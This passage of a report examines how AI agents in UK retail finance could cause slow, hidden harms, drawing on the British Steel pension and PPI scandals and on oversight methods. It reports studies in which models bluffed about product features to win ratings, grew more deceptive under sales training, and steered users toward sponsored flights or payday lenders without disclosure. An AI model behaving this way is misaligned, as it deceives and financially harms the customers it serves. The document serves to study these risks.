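The FCA tells people whose funds exceed the cost of replacing their old pensions that they received unsuitable advice but "haven't lost out as a result". It believes a court would probably calculate damages in a similar way. This argument is strong for a client old enough to buy an annuity, because they could buy back an income like the old one on the day of the calculation and keep the surplus. Any further payment would leave them better off than if they had never received the advice.

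Many steelworkers were too young to buy an annuity. The Complaints Commissioner argues that a fund cannot replicate the security of a guaranteed income, and that until someone buys an annuity their loss or gain "has not yet crystallised". On this view, bad advice has exposed the steelworkers to investment risk since they transferred, and nobody has compensated them for it. A finding of no loss in 2023 won't help someone who retires in 2035 if annuities have become expensive again or the fund has fallen.

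Some steelworkers wanted redress as a deferred annuity, which would guarantee an income from a future date and remove that risk. The FCA discussed such products with providers but says that none offered a detailed enough proposal. It also saw other obstacles: it could not force people to buy a particular product, there were tax and age restrictions, and the redress might exceed what a court would award. The Complaints Commissioner had no power to review the scheme's method and found no developed alternative that the FCA had unreasonably refused. But in an interim reply to the FCA, the Commissioner (2026) maintained that steelworkers "have not been put back in the position they would have been in".

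Which view is more convincing depends largely on the client's age. A 60-year-old with a surplus can turn it into a guaranteed income and has probably lost nothing. For a 45-year-old, the same surplus depends on a forecast holding for another decade or more, and a fair measure of the harm would include the cost of insuring against that forecast being wrong.

The amount of compensation owed would be a poor measure of how well an AI agent gives this kind of advice. By that measure, the same recommendations would have looked disastrous at the start of 2022 and nearly harmless in 2026. The expert reviewers at British Steel judged the advice separately from the loss, so they could record 47 people as badly advised even though the calculation showed they were owed nothing.

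## What kinds of slow harm AI agents can cause, and how fast they build up

AI agents in British retail finance mostly do smaller jobs than recommending a pension transfer. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that businesses were using agents mainly for limited tasks, such as answering service requests and processing refunds, and that agents often passed cases to staff. In November the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out what it expects of firms and technology providers in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator now sees firms moving from experiments to deployment and is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest quickly and on a large scale.

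The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles that a person can have alongside an AI system.

| Role of the person | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and works with the person | Compares savings products while the customer refines the search |
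| Consultant | Leads, with guidance from the person | Builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions, and the person authorises the key ones | Prepares a transfer for the customer to approve |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits while the person monitors the results | Moves balances and pays bills across several providers |

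If an AI agent acts with little or no approval of each step, its user is an observer. Approvers are a borderline case, because a customer who authorises a transfer without understanding it has little more control than an observer.

Mills found that the first uses of AI in retail finance mostly left people as operators or collaborators. Software teams had gone further, with agents writing code for developers to approve, and some firms had several agents working together on internal processes. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), 52 per cent of financial firms are experimenting with agents. In the United States, the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own agents to trade by set criteria. British banks were still preparing customer trials at the end of 2025, according to Reuters'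 *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*. A Lloyds executive said then that the bank might one day automatically move savings into tax-free accounts if customers had agreed beforehand.

In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review, 20 per cent said they would definitely or probably use AI that acts on its own towards goals they set. Among people who had shopped for a pension or retirement savings in the past year, 29 per cent had used AI to help, though that group had only about 250 respondents.

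When customers build their own agents, there is no deployer to hold responsible. In Mills's outline of who might be liable, the customer is responsible for the agent's choice of provider, and the provider only for carrying out the transaction.

### Five kinds of slow harm

Slow harms differ in how anyone could come to notice them, and this affects which tools can work.

A *recorded bad decision* is the closest to what happened at British Steel. An agent recommends the wrong pension option, the deployer has a record of it, and the customer eventually feels the shortfall. Debt advice and consumer support bodies have already told Mills about people who first asked a general-purpose AI service for help and got incorrect information. Those errors came to light because the people then saw a human adviser, which someone with a wrong answer about a pension might never do. A retirement loss that appears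 a decade after an agent caused it is still hypothetical, since agents of this kind have not existed that long.

An *unseen omission* is a harm in which the customer never learns that they missed something. Suppose an agent manages a family's budget competently but never mentions a state benefit they could claim. The family sees that the bills are paid and has no reason to complain. Mills warns that customers may see only the options an AI system has selected, and that models may reduce some people's access to products because of patterns linked to disadvantage. The result could also look normal. Only 30 per cent of UK adults hold life or income protection insurance, so a customer who lacks it because an agent never offered it would be in the majority. To find this harm, someone would have to compare what the agent offered to different groups of people.

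A *thinly spread loss* costs each person too little to be worth pursuing. If an agent puts £5,000 of savings in an account paying 0.3 percentage points less than a suitable alternative, the customer loses £15 a year. Across two million customers, that comes to £30 million a year. Both Mills and the CMA warn that agents could steer people towards products that are more profitable for a business and worse for the customer. The CMA adds that pricing agents at different firms might weaken competition by reacting to each other, even if the firms never communicate. Comparing one firm's prices with its rivals' would then reveal little, because they would all be too high. Both sources present these as risks, not as measured harms.

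Agents also make things that people rely on, and these can contain a *hidden defect*. Suppose an agent writes the program a pension provider uses to calculate benefits, and the program mishandles people who divorced before retiring. The error could go unnoticed for years, until enough divorced members retire. The agent made no decision about any customer when it wrote the faulty line, so a search through customer files would not lead back to the agent. This example is invented, but the conditions for it already exist. Software engineering is the most mature use of AI in the financial industry, according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

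*Gradual dependence* may develop without any identifiable bad decision. Mills reports concerns that people who keep handing financial choices to AI could become less able to judge its answers, or to manage if the service fails. About 7 per cent of adults in the survey had little confidence in using AI but tended to trust what it told them, which made them the most exposed to over-reliance.

The closest evidence comes from outside finance. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional harm from AI can build up over weeks or months even though no single response is harmful, so tests of single responses miss it. This supports the general idea that harm can build up gradually, but doesn't show that people lose financial skills. It is also reasonable to think that many people would lose little. As Mills acknowledges, someone who has always found pensions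 baffling may do better with a reliable agent than alone. Depending on the agent would hurt them if it became unreliable, or if its owner withdrew it or raised the price.

### Thousands of decisions and one model

PPI and pension transfers usually involved one main decision per customer, with a date and a document. An agent that manages someone's money may never make a single main decision like that. Mills expects that highly autonomous AI could make "thousands of micro-decisions" for a customer, who may suffer a loss before becoming aware of it. Mills also expects that consent given once at the start may not be enough.

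Suppose an agent moves a customer's spare cash between accounts once a day, and each choice is on average 10p worse than it should have been. After ten years it has made about 3,650 choices and cost the customer about £365. A reviewer could defend any one of them, because a sensible person might easily accept a 10p loss for convenience. The fault is in the pattern, so a useful review would assess the agent's way of choosing rather than individual choices. Fund managers who trade for clients have long posed a similar problem, mostly for people with substantial investments, but agents could extend it to anyone with a current account.

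Agents at competing firms may also run on the same model. If the provider releases an update with a flaw in how it handles inflation, agents at every firm that installs it could start making the same mistake in the same week. Mistakes by human advisers were never fully independent either. In the British Steel case, most advisers had the same reason to recommend a transfer, but their firms employed different people, who gave good advice to some clients and bad advice to others.

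Suppose a market has ten firms of equal size, each with a 10 per cent chance of using an agent with a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, one firm in ten has a flawed agent on average, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and any flaw comes from that model, the average is the same, but the chance that every customer in the market is served by a flawed agent rises to 10 per cent.

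A shared flaw is also harder to notice from inside a firm, because the firm's results will look normal next to its competitors'. Mills similarly argues that when a widely used model is updated, each firm may see only a signal too weak to prompt action, while the full pattern is visible only across the market. He therefore wants the FCA to monitor outcomes across firms.

Agents built on the same model do not always make the same errors, because deployers give them different instructions and data. One firm's controls may also catch errors that another's miss. An advantage of a shared flaw is that once someone diagnoses it at one firm, the others know what to look for.

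### How victims accumulate

The number of people an agent harms before anyone notices depends on how many it serves, how often it serves them badly and how long the harm stays hidden. If *c* is the number of new customers a year, *s* the share badly served and *L* the latency in years, the number harmed before the first sign is

*N = c × s × L*.

Consider an invented retirement-income agent, which a pension company offers to customers when they retire. It recommends how much of their savings to withdraw each year. Once a customer agrees to the plan, the agent pays out the money and adjusts the amount as circumstances change. It takes on 20,000 new customers a year and sets withdrawals too high for 8 per cent of them, and the first sign of harm appears after seven years. By then the number of people it has served badly is

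*20,000 × 0.08 × 7 = 11,200*.

One of them might be a woman who retires at 66 with £200,000. The agent lets her withdraw £14,000 a year when £11,000 would have been prudent. If her investments earn 3 per cent a year above inflation, her money runs out when she is about 85 instead of about 93. After the first year she has £192,000 left rather than £195,000, a difference that is easy to overlook, especially as she has had an extra £3,000 to spend. After seven years the gap has grown to about £23,000, but even then she may think that retirement is just expensive.

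In less than five months, the invented agent would take on as many customers as the British Steel scheme lost to transfers.

The formula assumes that the flaw was there from the start and that the intake stays constant, but a successful product would probably grow. If the number of new customers rose by half each year from the same starting point, the agent would have served about 51,500 people badly after seven years, most of whom would have joined in the last two. The formula also counts only the people affected before the first sign of harm, and harm continues until someone acts on that sign. PPI sales went on for years after Citizens Advice published its first warning. If the pension company took two years to investigate and correct its agent, the agent would serve another 3,200 people badly at a constant intake, in addition to the original 11,200.

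With a constant intake, half of the 11,200 victims would have joined in the most recent three and a half years and would still have most of their savings. The company could spare them much of the harm by reducing their withdrawals, whereas a steelworker who had already transferred out of the old scheme could not simply rejoin it.

The inputs are quite different for other kinds of slow harm. Slightly worse prices might affect every customer, making *s* close to 100 per cent. An omission might never produce a sign by itself, and then the number of victims keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

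### Could AI cause another PPI in two weeks?

An unnamed compliance executive at a "major UK wealth manager" warned that the payment protection insurance (PPI) scandal "could happen in two weeks with AI", according to City AM's *AI could trigger a PPI level scandal in 'two weeks'*. The remark comes from a report by the compliance company Zango, based on interviews with 27 senior finance leaders and four roundtables with another 60 practitioners. Whalen (2026) also covered the report in *Lack of AI governance leaves financial services vulnerable, senior leaders warn*. Zango develops AI agents for compliance work (FF News, *New Cross-industry Research on the Future of AI Governance in Financial Services*, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in firms taking such warnings seriously. The warning could still be right, but it is one person's estimate, and City AM gives no calculation to support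 it.

It is far-fetched to think that AI agents could literally sell as many policies in two weeks as firms sold in the whole history of payment protection insurance. They would have to complete about four million sales a day, which is far beyond the bounded tasks that the Competition and Markets Authority described in March.

General-purpose AI services come closer to having the necessary reach. Mills estimates that about nine million UK adults already use AI for financial questions. After a flawed update, a popular model could give many of them the same bad answer within a fortnight, although they would have to act on it to be harmed.

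The claim is more useful if it means that AI could speed up the selling. If the retirement-income agent took on seven years' worth of customers, or 140,000 people, in two weeks, it would serve 11,200 of them badly. The first sign would still be seven years away, because the customers would age no faster. If the agent somehow kept up that pace, it would serve another 11,200 people badly every fortnight until the company ran out of people to sign up. The Zango report itself warns that problems could "compound significantly before anything visibly goes wrong", which describes the danger better than the two-week figure does.

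When harm shows quickly, an agent's speed makes the fault easier to find. If an agent sends thousands of payments to the wrong accounts, many customers will complain within days. High sales volume can also help with products like PPI, because the totals of premiums and claims would become reliable sooner, but the insurer would still have to wait for borrowers to fall ill or lose their jobs.

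## Why an AI agent's decision can pass review and still do harm

People who rate an AI model's answers usually do so within minutes, long before anyone could know whether following the advice was wise. Developers use such ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Raters who cannot see an answer's consequences can only judge how good it looks. Training on their ratings tends to remove the mistakes they notice and leave the ones that look good to them. Those mistakes may well also look good to a reviewer who checks an agent's decisions at the time.

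### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a chatbot that advised customers on what to buy, where to eat and which online course to take. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three options. The chatbot could see each option's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Some features were marked as unspecified, so the chatbot could bluff about them.

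The researchers scored each customer's choice by its true utility. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that failed the requirement scored −1. Any other choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

In the ordinary version of the training, a rater compared two conversations and immediately picked the more satisfactory one. In the hindsight version, the rater chose after seeing another model's simulation of what happened after the purchase, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. A larger language model played both the customer and the rater. In a separate check, its preferences matched those of a majority of human participants in all ten scenarios.

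The simulation does not have to be very accurate. Its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

A chatbot built on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate ratings reached a simulated satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. When the chatbot was trained with hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18. In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest 8K television. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set whose resolution was unspecified and told the customer it was 8K. The one trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that met the requirement.

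The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and assigned half to each kind of chatbot, this time built on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service after deciding, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
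| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A firm that surveyed its customers on the day of the sale would have found no meaningful difference between the two chatbots.

However, training with hindsight corrects only the faults that hindsight reveals. In another of the paper's examples, the chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The racks would work, so a customer who never learned about the cheaper model would probably be content, and simulating that customer's experience would not expose the omission.

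Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages, and that people differ in their preferences and tolerance for risk. Their chatbots used small models that newer ones replaced long ago. The outcomes they studied also appeared quickly, since a buyer finds out a television's resolution soon after unpacking it.

The paper's own theory suggests how much harder slow harm would be. Let *γ* be the discount factor, the weight given to a person's welfare next year relative to this year. If the simulation looks *N* years ahead, the part it leaves out can be as large as

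*γᴺ⁺¹*

as a share of the greatest possible lifetime difference between two ways of advising. With an illustrative *γ* of 0.97, a simulation that looks one year ahead could miss up to 94 per cent of that difference, and one that looks 20 years ahead could still miss 53 per cent. A simulation for pension advice would therefore have to run for decades, and would need sensible assumptions about interest rates throughout.

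More recent work suggests the underlying problem persists. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and still rely on single-session ratings because these are cheap. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends following users beyond a session to distinguish momentary relief from lasting benefit. Neither paper repeats the hindsight experiment on a current model.

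There is also evidence that models don't always tell people what they want to hear. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether seven leading models would soften their warnings to investors who were already keen on a fraudulent scheme. Across 3,360 advisory conversations about legitimate, risky and fraudulent investments, investors' enthusiasm did not suppress fraud warnings and, if anything, slightly increased them. But a promise of 40 per cent a year with no volatility looks suspicious immediately, so raters can reward a warning about it without waiting for the outcome.

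### Models that sell

Many deployers will want their agents to sell things. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics. Another model played 20 customers choosing between two pitches for the same product, and the training reinforced the pitches most of them preferred. A separate model then checked the pitches against the product descriptions for misrepresentation. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description did not mention silicone.

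The researchers trained Llama with two methods. After the first, it won 56.3 per cent of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent. After the second, which also taught it to predict customers' comments, it won 55.9 per cent, and misrepresentation rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the first method and the deception figure from the second.

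Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half under the first method, from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, with almost no gain in sales. Training to sell therefore made both models less truthful, but the evidence that higher sales required dishonesty is weaker. The increases are also hard to spot because they are small in absolute terms. A reviewer using a standard statistical test would have to read about 36,000 pitches from before the training and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent.

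The effect of training on deception seems to depend on what a task rewards. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared models before and after the tuning, including RLHF, that turns them into assistants. Deception fell by up to 70 per cent in a cooperative conversation about nutrition. But in a conversation about housing, where deception could help the model succeed, it rose by 32 per cent in one Llama model and 235 per cent in a larger one.

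A deployer can also bias a model just by giving it instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants and encouraged but did not require them to favour airlines that paid the booking company commission. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flights more than half the time, although these cost nearly twice as much as the alternatives. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

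When users asked to book an unsponsored flight, the models often also mentioned a sponsored one. On average, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65 per cent of these cases. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, so a reviewer who checked every factual claim in the transcripts would have found nothing wrong.

In a further test, the user was in financial trouble and the sponsor offered payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. Nine of the ten models shown recommended the lender at least 60 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can evidently take a sponsor's instructions without promoting whatever the sponsor sells.

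In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI ones. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 1.0 per cent of trials, down from 46.9 per cent. That helps a customer who thinks to ask for a table, but an observer, in Mills's sense, has left the agent to do the asking.

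*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a fifth of the books had been randomly designated as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this to 55.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, the share was lower, at 40.7 per cent, but only 14.6 per cent of people reported noticing any bias.

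Few users would have complained about the persuasion. People who used chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search page and about as willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

It isn't clear how much harm this did, since a randomly chosen book may be just as enjoyable as any other. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that none of the studies of sponsored recommendations it reviews treats a model's choice of product as equivalent to the benefit a person gets. Agents that shop for customers may also behave differently. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that they were less likely to pick products tagged "Sponsored" but much more likely to pick products tagged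 "Overall Pick".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to the models in these experiments, so the rates for particular models are out of date. Newer models may not be better. In the flight test, larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

A common safeguard is to have a person check an AI system's decision with the help of an explanation. In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested how well explanations work. They showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications, which an algorithm had accepted or rejected, and paid them for correctly accepting or challenging its decisions. Three of the rejections were wrong. The algorithm had used incorrect data about one applicant, relied on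 a single fact about another's past debts, and ignored relevant facts about the third, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The table shows the share who judged correctly and the share who felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

| Explanation | All five cases | Incorrect data | Reliance on one fact | Relevant facts ignored | Felt confident |
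|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data available to the algorithm | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Facts it used and their importance | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Elements of both | 78% | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Elements of both, plus the exact decision rule | 75% | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Explaining more of the algorithm's logic made people more confident and, overall, less accurate. Belton and colleagues suggest that such an explanation may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule and forget to ask whether the rule was good. Reviewers of PPI files could make a similar mistake when they confirmed that the paperwork was complete.

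The participants were members of the public, so trained staff might do better. Because every group received some explanation, the experiment cannot show that explanations are worse than none. The explanations were accurate, whereas the reasons an AI agent gives for a decision may not be.

People usually learn to distrust a machine by seeing it fail, but staff who review an agent's decisions all day can't see failures that emerge years later. The invented retirement-income agent from the previous section set withdrawals too high for 8 per cent of its customers. A reviewer who approved every plan unread would be right 92 per cent of the time, and the first sign of any mistake would appear only after seven years. The bad plans would also resemble one another, so after a few hundred of them a £14,000 withdrawal might start to look normal.

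A deployer could give its reviewers quicker feedback by planting plans with known faults among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would show whether they were paying attention, but only for the kinds of fault someone had thought to plant.

### Wrong decisions and bad luck

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve some decisions that end badly through bad luck. A decision is wrong only if a competent adviser would not have made it with the information available at the time, including the answers to any questions the adviser should have asked.

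Some decisions are wrong because the agent overlooked information already in the file. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models giving investment advice relied mainly on how much risk clients said they would accept, and largely ignored how much they could afford to take. A client with small savings and an urgent need for cash might therefore get a risky portfolio because she called herself adventurous. A reviewer who compared the portfolio with her stated preference would find that it matched, much as the transfer advice matched what many steelworkers said they wanted.

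Other wrong decisions result from a question the agent didn't ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* treats an agent's choice of questions as a possible way to steer customers. If an agent never asks about debts, its file will show none, and its recommendation may look suitable to a reviewer.

Bad luck is different because the facts that would make the decision look bad do not exist yet. In the earlier example, a woman retires at 66 with £200,000. The prudent plan pays her £11,000 a year and the imprudent one pays £14,000. How long her money lasts depends on how much her investments earn above inflation.

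| Plan | Earns 0% a year | Earns 3% a year | Earns 5.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £11,000 a year | 84 | 93 | Never |
| £14,000 a year | 80 | 85 | 95 |

Someone who judged these plans only by their results could easily rank them the wrong way round. The prudent plan fails a year earlier in a bad market than the imprudent £14,000 plan does in an ordinary one, and in a very good market the £14,000 plan lasts until she is 95. The £14,000 plan was still wrong, because when the agent made it, nobody could count on a very good market.

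Bad luck early on can also lead to a wrong decision later. If her investments earn nothing for ten years, the prudent plan leaves her with £90,000 at 76. An agent that kept paying out £11,000 a year without reconsidering would be ignoring information it now had. A human adviser who met her once might have a defence for not revising the plan, but an agent managing her money every month would not.

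Looking at many customers helps separate bad decisions from bad luck if each person's luck is independent. Illness and redundancy affect only some borrowers, so poor results across thousands of them suggest that the decisions were bad. But interest rates change for everyone at once, so studying more former members of the British Steel pension scheme would not have averaged out the effect of those changes.

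Reviewers can judge some faults without waiting for an outcome. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that AI developers owe their users a duty of loyalty, and that a conflict of interest breaches this duty even if it causes no harm. On this view, correcting an agent's behaviour isn't enough if the company still profits from steering users and controls how the agent responds. A reviewer could apply a similar test on the first day by asking what the deployer earns from each product its agent can recommend.

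### Reading every file

Human compliance teams usually read a small sample of files, whereas software can read all of them. CCTA's *Look before you leap*, an article from a British trade body for lenders, argues that AI-driven quality assurance helps firms monitor outcomes and respond to emerging harms. A trade body has an interest in making that case, but arithmetic supports part of it. If a fault affects 20 of 20,000 customer files, a team that reads 400 files has only about a 33 per cent chance of seeing any of the faulty ones. A program that reads every file will at least cover all 20.

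Reviewing software may not recognise faulty sales. Powdthavee's models outperformed a group of 1,201 people at detecting investment fraud, which is encouraging for faults that are visible in the file. Payment protection insurance (PPI) had many of these, such as sales to people who could never claim. If an AI agent made the sale, software could also read the sales conversation, without mystery shoppers.

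Software also allows experiments that would be impractical with human advisers. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that a model's tendency to favor a particular brand would not distort the results. Before launch, a deployer could similarly give its agent the same invented customer hundreds of times, changing only which product pays the highest commission. If the recommendation follows the commission, the deployer has found the bias before any real customer loses money.

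False alarms would limit what a firm could do with automated checks. If the program caught 19 of the 20 bad files but also flagged 2 per cent of the good ones, staff would have to read about 420 files to find those 19. The human team read roughly as many, so this is still a considerable improvement. But staff who find nothing wrong in 95 per cent of the flagged files may start to dismiss the rest.

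The checking program can also fail without anyone noticing. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight test, the model they used as a judge ran out of room for its answers, and their software recorded every trial as "unclear". They measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7 per cent, whereas the original results implied about 65 per cent. They found the fault because they could compare their result with published figures. A firm checking its own new agent would have no such figures, and might wrongly conclude that the agent rarely made sponsored recommendations.

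Automated checks could remove most of the delay in detecting some slow harms. A program could test each of the retirement-income agent's plans against thousands of possible market histories on the day the agent made it, and would flag the £14,000 withdrawals. But if the program used the same overoptimistic forecast of returns as the agent, it would approve all of those withdrawals.

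## Finding slow harm: complaints, outcome tracking and proxy measures

If the retirement-income agent's £14,000 withdrawals pass every check at the time, the fault can be discovered only from what happens to the customers. Nobody reopens files or works out compensation until somebody suspects a problem, often because of a complaint.

To complain, a customer has to notice a loss, connect it with a decision that may be years old, and decide that complaining is worth the trouble. The woman who retired at 66 might need seven years just to notice her loss. Four years after most of the British Steel transfers, only a quarter of the people advised to leave the pension scheme had complained.

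Complaint numbers also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of decisions. Complaints about payment protection insurance (PPI) surged before the 2019 deadline for making them, long after most of the policies were sold. People will complain after a market crash even if their financial advice was sound, and a boom will keep those with bad advice from complaining. Some slow harms produce hardly any complaints.

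| Kind of slow harm | Complaints to expect | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded bad decision | Some, years late | Following customers' results |
| Unseen omission | None, since customers don't know what they missed | Counting how many eligible people the agent told |
| Thinly spread loss | Almost none at £15 a year each | Comparing prices or returns across all customers |
| Hidden defect | None until the defect affects someone | Testing unusual cases, such as divorced members |
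| Gradual dependence | Few, perhaps after an outage | Asking customers to do a task without the agent |

Complaints become more informative when someone adds them up across firms. Suppose ten firms use the same model and each normally receives 20 complaints a year about retirement income. A flaw raises this to 26 at each firm. A single firm would see 26 or more by chance about one year in nine, so its managers would probably ignore the increase. Across all ten firms, the total rises from 200 to 260, which would happen by chance less than once in ten thousand years.

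### Following customers by cohort

A deployer can also look for harm by grouping customers into cohorts, based on the date they joined and the version of the agent that served them, and tracking how much each cohort has saved, spent or lost. To judge those results, it needs to compare them with the results of similar people served by a human adviser, an older version of the agent or another firm.

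A standard rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n = 16σ² / δ²*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of people's results, a measure of how much they vary, and *δ* is the difference to detect. The 16 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. If yearly results vary by 10 per cent and the agent costs its customers 0.5 per cent a year, each group needs

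*16 × 10² / 0.5² = 6,400 people*.

An agent with 20,000 new customers a year could manage that if the flaw affected all of them. But if it affects only 8 per cent of them, and they lose 0.5 per cent a year, the average shortfall across all customers is only 0.04 per cent, and each group would need a million people. Comparing only the customers most likely to be affected would work better, if the company could guess who they were.

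If each year's luck is independent of the last, averaging four years of results cuts the number of people needed from 6,400 to 1,600, though it also allows three more years of harm. But no sample is large enough to remove luck that a whole group shares. Suppose the agent's customers hold 10 percentage points more of their savings in shares than the comparison group, and shares beat bonds by 15 points that year. The agent's customers would earn 1.5 points more from this alone, which would hide a shortfall of 0.5 points.

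Frequent updates shrink the cohorts too. If the model provider released a new version every two months, only about 3,300 people would join under each one, and existing customers would probably move to the new version. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, lists long experiments on changing products as an open problem, because they measure the effect of the whole sequence of changes and it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

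People who choose an agent may also be younger, richer or more confident than people who choose a human adviser. Adjusting for these differences statistically is unreliable. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, estimates of the long-run effect that didn't use random assignment were often inaccurate, and sometimes wrong about its direction. A deployer could avoid this problem by keeping a random few per cent of customers on the older version, but it would then be giving them a service it believed to be worse.

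If every firm moves to the same model, no comparison group remains. Earlier customers are a poor substitute because they faced different market conditions. A regulator could ask firms to keep some customers on a different model or a simple fixed rule, but it would have to ask before those alternatives disappear.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Even a perfect comparison takes decades if the outcome takes decades to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate a late effect from several early proxy measures, which statisticians call surrogates. The method combines data from an experiment, showing who received the new service and how they fared early on, with older records of people's early and late results. The older records need not mention the new service.

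1. In the older records, estimate how early results *S* and background facts *X*, such as age, predict the late outcome *Y*. This prediction, *μ(S, X)*, is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of people without the new service from the average of those with it. The difference is the estimated late effect.

Suppose the older records show that each extra percentage point of savings withdrawn in the first year is associated with money running out five years sooner. The woman with £200,000 withdraws 7 per cent in the first year under the imprudent plan and 5.5 per cent under the prudent one. On these invented figures, the index would predict after one year that her money will run out seven and a half years sooner under the imprudent plan.

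Athey and colleagues tested the method on a 1980s California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside put 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to predict that figure without using Riverside's later results. They used the records of 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment.

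| Data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 2 quarters | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| First 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's benefit faded, so anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have estimated nearly twice the true effect. The index's estimate was close after a year and a half but only half the true effect after six months, and an analyst at the time would not have known how long to wait. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have matched real long-term results. For AI agents that manage pensions, the long-term results needed to build such a library don't exist yet.

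The method assumes that the new service affects the late outcome only through the early results used as proxies. Once an analyst knows a person's early results, knowing whether that person used the service must not improve the prediction of the late outcome. An analyst cannot test this assumption with the two data sets, because neither contains service use, early results and the late outcome together. Athey and colleagues show that if the assumption fails and the outcome has no natural limits, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

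The past relationship between early measurements and later outcomes must also still hold. An index based on the years of low interest rates would have predicted large losses for many steelworkers who, by the FCA's measure, later had none. According to Sigerson and colleagues, permanent services pose a further problem because they keep affecting people after the early measurements end. For example, a retirement agent that behaves well in its first year can still cause harm in its tenth.

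### Training an agent on the proxy

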